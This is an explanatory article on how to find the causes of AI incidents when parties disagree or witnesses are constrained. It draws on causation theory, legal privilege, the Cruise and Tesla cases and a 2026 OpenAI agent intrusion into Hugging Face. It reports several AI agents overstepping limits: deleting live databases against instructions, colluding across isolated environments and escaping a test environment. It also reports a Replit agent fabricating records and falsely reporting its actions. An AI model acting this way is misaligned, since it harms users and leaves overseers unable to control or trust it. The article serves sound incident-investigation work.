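# Finding the causes of AI incidents when witnesses disagree or cannot speak freely

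## What it means to find the cause of an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a breach of someone's rights, damage to property or the breakdown of a service people depend on. When someone tries to work out why it happened, the people and companies involved often name different causes. Some may be mistaken or lying, but several could equally be right, because an incident has many causes and each party has named only one.

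In a hypothetical case, a small retailer uses an agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, to tidy up its software. An engineer tells the agent not to change the live database, which holds the customers' orders. Three hours later, the agent deletes the database. The engineer blames the model for ignoring an instruction. The model's developer points out that the retailer gave the agent a password that allowed deletion. The retailer's managers blame the firm that sold them the agent software, because the software dropped the engineer's instruction when it shortened the session's history to save space. When the engineer asks the model for an explanation, it generates text to the effect that it mistook the database for a test copy, and all four accounts could be true.

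AI Investigations, an open reference site for people who investigate AI incidents, lists real incidents similar to this case. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. In February 2026, another agent emptied a user's inbox despite an instruction not to act. The usual explanation of the inbox incident is that the software had condensed the agent's history, but this comes from the user alone, and nobody else has examined it.

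If the retailer's database had refused the command, the event would have been a near miss, and authorities disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act both require actual harm, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near harms. The OECD's definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so an event can qualify before anyone has established its cause.

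### Four questions that run together

Establishing what happened means working out which commands ran, in what order, and with what results. For an agent, the main source is the transcript, the stored record of one run's inputs, reasoning, actions and results. The reasoning is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts or answers. Outsiders rarely see this material. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that companies report to the existing incident databases voluntarily, so the entries usually lack anything as sensitive as a chain of thought.

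Even when everyone can see what happened, it can be unclear which system or person did it. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Matplotlib software project who had rejected its code change. Anyone could read the post, but according to AI Investigations, nobody has reliably identified who was running the agent, and people still dispute how far it acted on its own.

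The causal question is why the incident happened, and for a model the answer may lie in its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A model that earned its rewards by finishing tasks might come to treat a prohibition as an obstacle. If the retailer's transcript showed the agent noting the engineer's instruction and working round it, investigators would suspect misalignment, which is behaviour by a model that pursues something its developers or users did not want. If the instruction had been lost from the text the model received, the same deletion would look like an ordinary malfunction. Investigators often cannot tell the two apart from behaviour alone, and AI Investigations counts at least five competing uses of the phrase "agentic misalignment". Using the word "misalignment"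 in an investigation's opening brief therefore does harm, and it belongs in the findings instead.

Who is to blame depends on duties, contracts and what people could have foreseen, as well as on causes. Aviation has worked hard to separate blame from causes. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* recommended that the United Nations aviation agency define causes as the acts, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and state that identifying them does not assign fault or liability. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that this disclaimer works. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argues that the media often read only the paragraph headed "causes", and that the public takes it for a list of culprits. The federation wants "contributing factors" instead, and investigators in Australia, Brazil and several other countries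 already avoid the word "cause". Their caution is understandable, but using one label hides the difference between a condition that made a deletion somewhat more likely and a condition without which it could not have happened.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking legal tradition first establish "cause in fact" and then "proximate" or legal cause, which limits how far responsibility extends. In one English case, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die. It is easy to show that the stabbing was a factual cause of her death. Whether it was also the legal cause is a further question, and scholars dispute whether such questions concern fact or policy.

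### Immediate causes, contributing factors and root causes

Investigators sort causes by how close they are to the harm. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) sets out the definitions the agency adopted after finding several conflicting ones in its own guidelines and training courses. An immediate cause is an event or condition that occurred just before the outcome and directly produced it, and without which the outcome would not have occurred. NASA calls this a "proximate cause", a term that has a different meaning in law. A root cause is an underlying condition, further back, whose correction would prevent this event and others like it. NASA looks for root causes in budgets, policies, staffing and management decisions, and expects to find more than one. A contributing factor may have helped to bring about the outcome, but removing it would not have been enough to prevent it.

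NASA's example is a blown fuse that puts out the lights. Replacing the fuse restores the light, and repairing the short circuit that blew it protects that one wire. If the wire frayed because nobody had budgeted for maintenance, other wires are fraying too. In the retailer's case, the immediate cause is the delete command. A deeper cause is the password, which gave too much access, perhaps because the company never decided what access an agent should have. Similar names for the test and live databases might be a contributing factor.

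Now suppose the retailer also kept no backup. On NASA's definitions, the missing backup is a cause if the outcome under investigation is "the orders were lost for good", but not if it is "the database was deleted", because a backup would not have prevented the deletion. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor, which IFALPA quotes, is wider and includes anything whose removal would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. The missing backup fits that definition under either wording. Since the wording of the outcome partly determines what counts as a cause, an investigator should be slow to accept it from one of the parties.

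Ezell and colleagues adapt this way of thinking to agents. They look for an incident's causes in system factors (training, design, standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). In their example, an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained malicious instructions. The page and the poor filtering of the agent's inputs are both causes, but the developer can repair the filter, while somebody else can block the page.

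How far back an investigation goes is partly a practical matter. NASA has its analysts continue until they reach organisational factors, a problem the agency cannot correct, or the end of the data. A "root" cause can therefore be just the point where the evidence ran out, which is a real danger when the people who know the preceding cause are not free to talk. A 2005 draft handbook from the U.S. Department of Energy advises investigators to avoid using the word "cause" in the singular. Regulators have begun to ask for these distinctions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission asks companies for a likely cause at first and for definitive root causes in the final report, while under the OECD's reporting framework companies state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

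### The but-for test and its hard cases

Most of these definitions rest on the but-for test, which counts a condition as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. This is the dominant legal test for cause in fact. NASA also applies it to every item on an investigator's diagram of possible causes, removing an item if correcting it would not have prevented the outcome. The test works well in simple cases. For example, the retailer would still have its database without the agent's command.

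The test is less useful when several conditions are each necessary, because they all pass and it doesn't rank them. The deletion needed both the command and the password, so both count as causes. So do the engineer's decision to use an agent and the electricity supply. People usually shorten the list by treating some conditions as background, as when they attribute a fire to the match and ignore the oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) records that the philosopher David Lewis was dismissive of this distinction between causes and background conditions. Courts commonly hold each contributor liable for the whole harm.

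In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes that had "looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. If so, investigators could not trace the flattery to a single change.

The but-for test has the opposite problem when two sufficient causes act at once, because it identifies neither as a cause. Suppose one of the retailer's old clean-up scripts sent a delete command at the same instant as the agent, and either command alone would have deleted the database. Taking away just one command would not have prevented the deletion, so the owner of each system could truthfully say that their system made no difference. NASA's procedure would remove both commands from the diagram, or at most keep them as contributing factors, and the investigation would find no cause for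 the deletion.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. They describe a situation using variables and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. Let A be 1 if the agent sends the command, S be 1 if the script does, and D be 1 if the database is deleted. Either command is enough to delete the database, so D = max(A, S). The original version of the definition lets an investigator imagine the script switched off. When S is 0, whether the database is deleted depends on whether the agent sends the command, so the agent's command is a cause. The script's command is also a cause by the same reasoning.

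A later version, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is stricter about what one may imagine. A fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The fact and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the fact would have removed the outcome while some other variables (possibly none) stayed frozen at the values they actually had.
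- No smaller part of the fact would do the same work.

With S frozen at 1, removing the agent's command alone does not save the database, which survives only if both commands are removed. The pair is therefore the cause, because it is the smallest set of things that had to go differently. Each command is "part of a cause", which Halpern thinks is often what people mean by "cause" in ordinary speech. This version also distinguishes the two hard cases, because when the command and the password are both necessary, each is a cause by itself.

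The retailer's incident has one cause instead of two if the timestamps show that the script ran ten minutes after the agent and found nothing left to delete. The but-for test still clears the agent, because the script would have deleted the database anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. Halpern's treatment adds a variable for whether the script actually deleted anything, which it did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the agent's command, the database survives, so the agent's command is a cause and the script's is not. Courts likewise hold only the party who acted first liable.

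Philosophers have not settled these questions. Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the investigator puts into the model, and adding one that describes the mechanism can turn "part of a cause" into a cause. Halpern knows of no way to prove that any definition is the right one and asks only that it be useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an example in which Halpern accepts that the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong answer. Other accounts, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) surveys, define a cause as a necessary member of some set of conditions that together suffice. Investigators can ignore most of this disagreement because every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts a plain but-for cause as a cause, and in the harder cases the pressing job is to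 find out whether and when the script ran.

### This event, and events of this kind

"Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim about general causation, meaning that this kind of condition tends to produce this kind of event. "The drought caused the famine" is a claim about singular causation, meaning that one thing produced another on one occasion. An incident investigation needs a singular finding, and it would be a mistake to infer one from a general claim alone.

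Long sessions may well make agents lose early instructions, but in the retailer's case the instruction could still have been in the agent's context when it acted. Witnesses switch between claims about how agents generally behave and claims about what happened in a particular incident, sometimes in good faith. A developer may truthfully say that its model respected prohibitions 99 times in 100 in tests, but the model may still have violated one in the retailer's case.

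A model given the same input can act differently on different runs, so the question "Without this condition, would the agent have deleted the database?" may have no yes-or-no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes Lewis's version of the but-for idea for chance events, in which one event depends causally on another if, without the other, its chance of occurring would have been much lower than it actually was. Under this definition, someone who turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode is a cause of the explosion, even though the bomb might have exploded at the lower setting.

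Investigators can estimate such chances by resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with something edited. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 60 of 100 runs when the engineer's instruction is missing, but in only 4 of 100 when it is restored. By Lewis's definition, the loss of the instruction was a cause. But a few of those 60 deletions would presumably have happened anyway, and the figures cannot show whether the same is true of the deletion in the actual incident. The definition also doesn't specify how large a drop counts as "much less", so the parties could disagree about whether a fall from 60 to 50 is enough.

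### Witnesses and methods

The accounts come from four kinds of witness: staff who built, ran or supervised the system; companies speaking officially; outside parties such as customers, security researchers and journalists; and the model itself. Human accounts matter even where machines record a great deal. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in cloud services for generative AI. An investigator can also question the model, but AI Investigations advises treating its answers as artifacts to examine rather than as testimony.

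Contested testimony consists of accounts of the same event that cannot all be true. The four statements in the retailer's dispute are compatible, so they are not yet contested. The dispute would include contested testimony if the software firm insisted that the engineer's instruction was still in the agent's history at the moment of deletion. A constrained witness knows relevant facts but is limited in stating them by contract, law, employer, fear or redaction. An example would be a programmer at the software firm who has seen the history-shortening feature lose instructions before but has signed a confidentiality agreement. An outsider could not tell that programmer's silence from ignorance. To settle conflicting accounts, an investigator looks for evidence that fits one and not the other. Learning what a constrained witness knows takes legal permission, protection for the witness, or another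 source for the same fact.

Four methods turn such material into findings. In analysis of competing hypotheses, investigators check each piece of evidence against all the rival explanations, looking above all for evidence that counts against one. Bayesian reconstruction gives each explanation a starting probability and revises it according to how much better that explanation predicts the evidence than its rivals do. In root-cause analysis, investigators work backwards from the harm, asking why at each step, until they reach conditions that an organisation can correct. Incident databases group many events under common headings, so they help explain what generally causes incidents more than why one retailer lost its orders.

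## Employees, companies and outside investigators as witnesses

The retailer's most useful witness is the programmer who has seen the history-shortening feature lose instructions before, but a confidentiality agreement keeps the programmer from talking about it. Software companies use these agreements to protect customers' data and unreleased products. Whoever drafted this one probably never thought about incidents, but it still covers the fact the investigator needs.

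A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids even true criticism that reveals no secrets. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign one for life or risk losing equity they had already earned. The terms also forbade them to mention the agreement, so an outsider could not tell whether a silent former employee had nothing to report or had promised not to report it. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risks. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that fear of losing their jobs can silence people even when their contracts allow them to speak.

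Companies also face limits on what they can say. Explaining why an AI agent caused harm may require details of how the developer trained the model and what the scoring rule rewarded, which competitors would like to know. A company that withholds these details as trade secrets may be protecting real secrets as well as avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive matters.

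Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an investigator may still ask an engineer what happened. But the earliest account is often in interview notes that only the company can release, and sometimes nobody writes it down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often discourage forensic firms from writing reports in case a court orders their release.

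Honest witnesses who are free to talk can still misremember what they knew beforehand. In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow were. When later asked to recall their estimates, many overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An engineer who says after the deletion, "I always thought that password was dangerous", may be sincere but wrong. A message from the week before would be much better evidence of what the engineer thought.

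### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day to explain what had happened.

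Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise contradicted this, saying it had shown the department the full video at their meeting on 3 October.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and checked their accounts against more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that Cruise staff had played the full video, or tried to, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or completely. Staff had planned to play the video without describing what it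 showed, and nobody from Cruise said that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees already knew that it had. Cruise's claim that it had "shown" the video and the department's claim that it had not seen the dragging could therefore both have been honest.

The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The written report, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the charge. It had already agreed to pay the highway safety agency $1.5 million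 and California's utilities commission $112,500.

The admission does not simply overturn the law firm's finding. A written report has fixed contents, while people can dispute what a video call conveyed. Cruise also had a reason to accept the prosecutors' wording, because doing so avoided a trial. Even so, the case suggests that such a review is more reliable about what employees knew than about what they intended. Quinn Emanuel's findings about who knew of the dragging, and when, rest on messages that employees wrote before anyone was investigating them. Its finding about intent depends much more on what those employees later said about themselves to lawyers their employer was paying.

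### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the examination.

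The three spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned on two, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the unreleased model behind roughly 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

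The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on the first date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second. This period excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

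METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and describes them as forthcoming. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them followed requests from strangers on the message board. The researchers were free enough to mention a possible cause in training, but the terms of the investigation did not allow METR to test it.

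Some of what METR reports also rests on OpenAI's word. For example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps in the incident took place between 26 June and 6 July. METR attributes such statements to OpenAI, so readers can distinguish them from what the investigators checked. The investigators did check the most important point, which was whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had selected the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, and METR traced a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' board to confirm that the new set covered nearly all of the relevant agents.

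OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, although their private report to the company had used more than a hundred. It also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

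Critics said that nobody in another industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, held a right to redact, and could decline to invite the same investigators back. Some critics praised the investigators and directed their complaint at OpenAI. Others said a restricted outside report was still better than hearing only from the company.

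In a footnote to its report, METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it was aware it might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR admits that both concerns influenced some of its choices in writing, editing and handling redactions, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. The admission makes METR a more credible witness about its own position, but METR does not identify which sentences would have read differently. The pressure is most likely to have affected emphasis and tone. It is less likely to have caused an error in the number of agents or the order of events, which METR took from a large body of stored records. The restrictions on scope matter more, because they left METR with no findings on the model's training, where a root cause may lie.

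### What the California lawsuit changed

State officials could legally require OpenAI to produce evidence that METR could only request. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena that defined the incident to include any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models in July. That definition is broad enough to cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure that fell outside METR's dates. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

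California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment.

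Once foreseeability is at issue in court, answering even a plain factual question becomes risky. METR reported in August that heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, that OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, and that it approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July, the day before the main message board appeared. An engineer asked in August what the team thought of the outage could treat it as a technical question. The same engineer would now be wise to see a lawyer first, because "we were worried" supports the state's case and "we saw nothing unusual" may contradict an old message. Hindsight also makes it harder for even a well-meaning engineer to answer accurately, because the engineer now knows what the outage led to.

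A lawsuit affects the accuser's account as well. A complaint is one side's argument, and Bonta makes the allegations in this one on "information and belief", which means the state has not yet had to prove them. He says OpenAI thwarted his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information, but "constructively" is too vague to test. The number of documents OpenAI handed over and its stated legal grounds for withholding others would settle most of the dispute, and a court can order both sides to produce the correspondence that shows them.

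According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office, apparently in response to the subpoenas, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is important to whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, a question that METR's terms ruled out. The figure needs care because the published part of the dispute does not show what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, and the state has a reason to choose the most alarming description.

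OpenAI has cited METR's report in its own defence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company lists among its efforts that it "commissioned and published a separate independent report". The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is little help in deciding whether OpenAI took adequate care, because METR did not examine the safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or OpenAI's own investigation.

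A civil lawsuit may free people to speak. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse them from answering. But the court can seal commercially sensitive material, and the parties can settle before the evidence becomes public at trial.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to meet some of the objections to short visits. In September 2026 it said it would embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who could follow decisions as people made them and speak directly to staff (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). In October it began giving such access to a METR team. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent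 evaluators*, 2026). The evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

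These terms are better for a witness than OpenAI's. Employees know that their employer wants them to talk, and METR can tell readers when a redaction was unreasonable. But privileged material is still off limits, and after a serious incident that could include the company's own interviews with the engineers involved.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the terms, that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and that the two organisations are too close. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and compares this with the rules that would disqualify an accountant from auditing friends. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism but doesn't change the ties or Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. OpenAI has also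 turned to embedded assessors, but Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards exist for what such people should see or how they should report it, so knowing that someone is an embedded assessor is little guide to what they can tell the public.

Redaction can remove important evidence from even a long inquiry. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The review began before the October terms, and METR published its report on 5 November. METR said the redactions had removed most of its most informative evidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the whole report or a justification of each cut, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

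Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers go faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply dated the same day, Byrne (2026) argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for the report on those terms by 11 December. His argument is stronger, since White's stated concern was about competitors. Anthropic could still answer that showing the report to more people increases the risk of a leak, but White did not argue this in her letter.

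### How accident investigators and the law free witnesses

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, depends on the expertise of the companies it investigates. It admits them as "parties" if they send technical staff and keep out lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants. The engineers help to establish the facts and see what the board's staff see. The parties can propose findings, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. OpenAI's arrangement with METR reversed these roles. OpenAI controlled the scope and publication, while METR supplied expert labour.

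In return, a party may not release information from the investigation without the board's approval. In April 2018, the board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published details about the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Parties also still have their own interests to protect. Researchers at the RAND Corporation warned in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) that companies expecting lawsuits have reason to steer an investigation they are supposed to be helping.

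US law reduces that pressure by barring the use of any part of the board's report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. An engineer can help the board reach a frank conclusion without giving an injured passenger's lawyer an official finding of cause. But the board's regulations treat its staff's factual reports as separate documents, which courts can admit, and allow its investigators to testify about facts but not opinions. Lawyers can also still question the engineer about the engineer's own knowledge. The rule doesn't mention criminal charges, and a state's suit for an injunction and penalties, like California's, might well fall outside the words "civil action for damages".

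Confidential reporting brings in information from people who would otherwise say nothing. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics and removes their names before anyone else can use the reports. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator will not fine people or suspend their licences over an inadvertent violation if they filed a report within ten days and meet other conditions, such as a clean recent record. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could persuade the retailer's programmer to report that the software sometimes loses instructions. After the deletion, the people involved would need some other protection.

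A subpoena can compel unwilling witnesses to answer. It also protects willing ones, because an employee who answers under legal compulsion has not broken a promise to keep quiet. It does not reach privileged conversations, and under the US Constitution individuals may refuse to incriminate themselves, although companies may not. Officials also have to know what to request, and one who has never heard of history shortening will not ask for documents about it.

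Whistleblower laws protect people who come forward unasked. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for disclosures or using contracts to prevent disclosures. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

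The act leaves out many likely witnesses. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who sees something has to rely on other laws. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. An Anthropic employee who confides in METR is relying mainly on the company's encouragement, which the company could withdraw.

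Two older laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in any industry who report to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. Neither is much help to the retailer's programmer, who knows about a fault in a product but has no reason to think anyone has broken the law. SB 53 does not apply to a small software firm. Unless someone sues and obtains a subpoena, the investigator's best hope is that the firm will release the programmer from the agreement, or that the same fault appears in records the retailer already holds.

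## Rebuilding the sequence of events from logs and other records

The retailer may already hold a record that settles part of its dispute. The software firm might insist that the engineer's instruction was still in the agent's history when the agent deleted the database. If somebody saved the exact text the model received just before the delete command, an investigator can search it for the instruction without needing the programmer who cannot speak. The engineer's copy of the conversation is not enough, because it shows what the engineer typed, not what was left after the software shortened the conversation.

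Ezell and colleagues group the records needed to investigate an agent incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs hold all of the model's inputs and outputs, including web pages, reasoning and commands, with the time of each. They recommend a separate log for every component of the software around the model. At the retailer, such a log would show what the history-shortening feature removed. System documentation covers how the developer built the model and what changed between versions, and access lets an investigator run the same version again. Tool information includes what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got permission to use it, and the tool's state before and after. For the retailer, that means the password's permissions and the database's contents.

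Under this proposal, companies would put the less sensitive items in their incident reports and keep the rest for investigators who ask. That only helps if the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under the 30-day default, a customer who discovers damage six weeks later may find that the log has been deleted. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. The paper suggests keeping records longer wherever an agent handles money or does other risky work, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

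### From the first hour to a timeline

Shutting down an agent that is doing damage can destroy evidence. The text the model is working from, the programs it has started and its temporary files may exist only while the session runs. AI Investigations advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it from the network, then suspend it, and end the session last. At the retailer, cancelling the password would prevent further deletions while leaving the session intact. The advice is a first version that its author still wants people to test in the field. An agent moving quickly through many systems may leave no time to follow these steps.

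The investigator next collects copies of the relevant records from everyone who holds them. The retailer has the database's log, the software firm has the session history, and the model's developer may have the requests that reached the model. Comparing these records can show whether any are incomplete. If the session history contains 212 requests and the developer received 230, the investigator can tell that the history is missing 18 without anyone admitting it.

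A complete record can still be false, so investigators also have to check its integrity. AI Investigations recommends checking whether the agent could write to its own record. In the Replit case, according to the site, the agent fabricated records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the deleted database. A log on a machine that the agent could not reach is better evidence than a file in the agent's own folder. Investigators can detect changes to their own copies by recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that will no longer match if anyone changes the file.

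Clocks on different machines often show different times. Suppose the retailer's old clean-up script started at 14:02 by one server's clock, and the database recorded the deletion at 14:05 by another's. The script appears to have started before the deletion. But if both logs record the same earlier login, at 13:30 in the first and 13:40 in the second, the first clock is ten minutes behind the second. By the database's clock, the script started at 14:12, seven minutes after the deletion, so it could not have caused it.

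Once the clocks are aligned, the investigator can put the events in order, noting which record supports each one and whether anyone observed it directly or only inferred it. Periods without records belong on the timeline too, because readers will otherwise assume that nothing happened during them.

### A file that Tesla said it did not have

Sometimes the company that holds a record denies having it. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car after the driver looked down for a dropped phone. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked for the collision data the car had saved, and Tesla said it did not have the data.

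The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working with the plaintiffs' experts had recovered data from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent Tesla a file about the collision within minutes and then deleted its local copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it. The recovered data disproved what Tesla had said about the file, but nothing stored in the car could show whether Tesla had concealed the file or overlooked it, because that is a question about intention, as in the Cruise case.

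The data also helped the plaintiffs' experts reconstruct what Autopilot had registered before the impact. In August 2025, a jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

### The attack on Hugging Face

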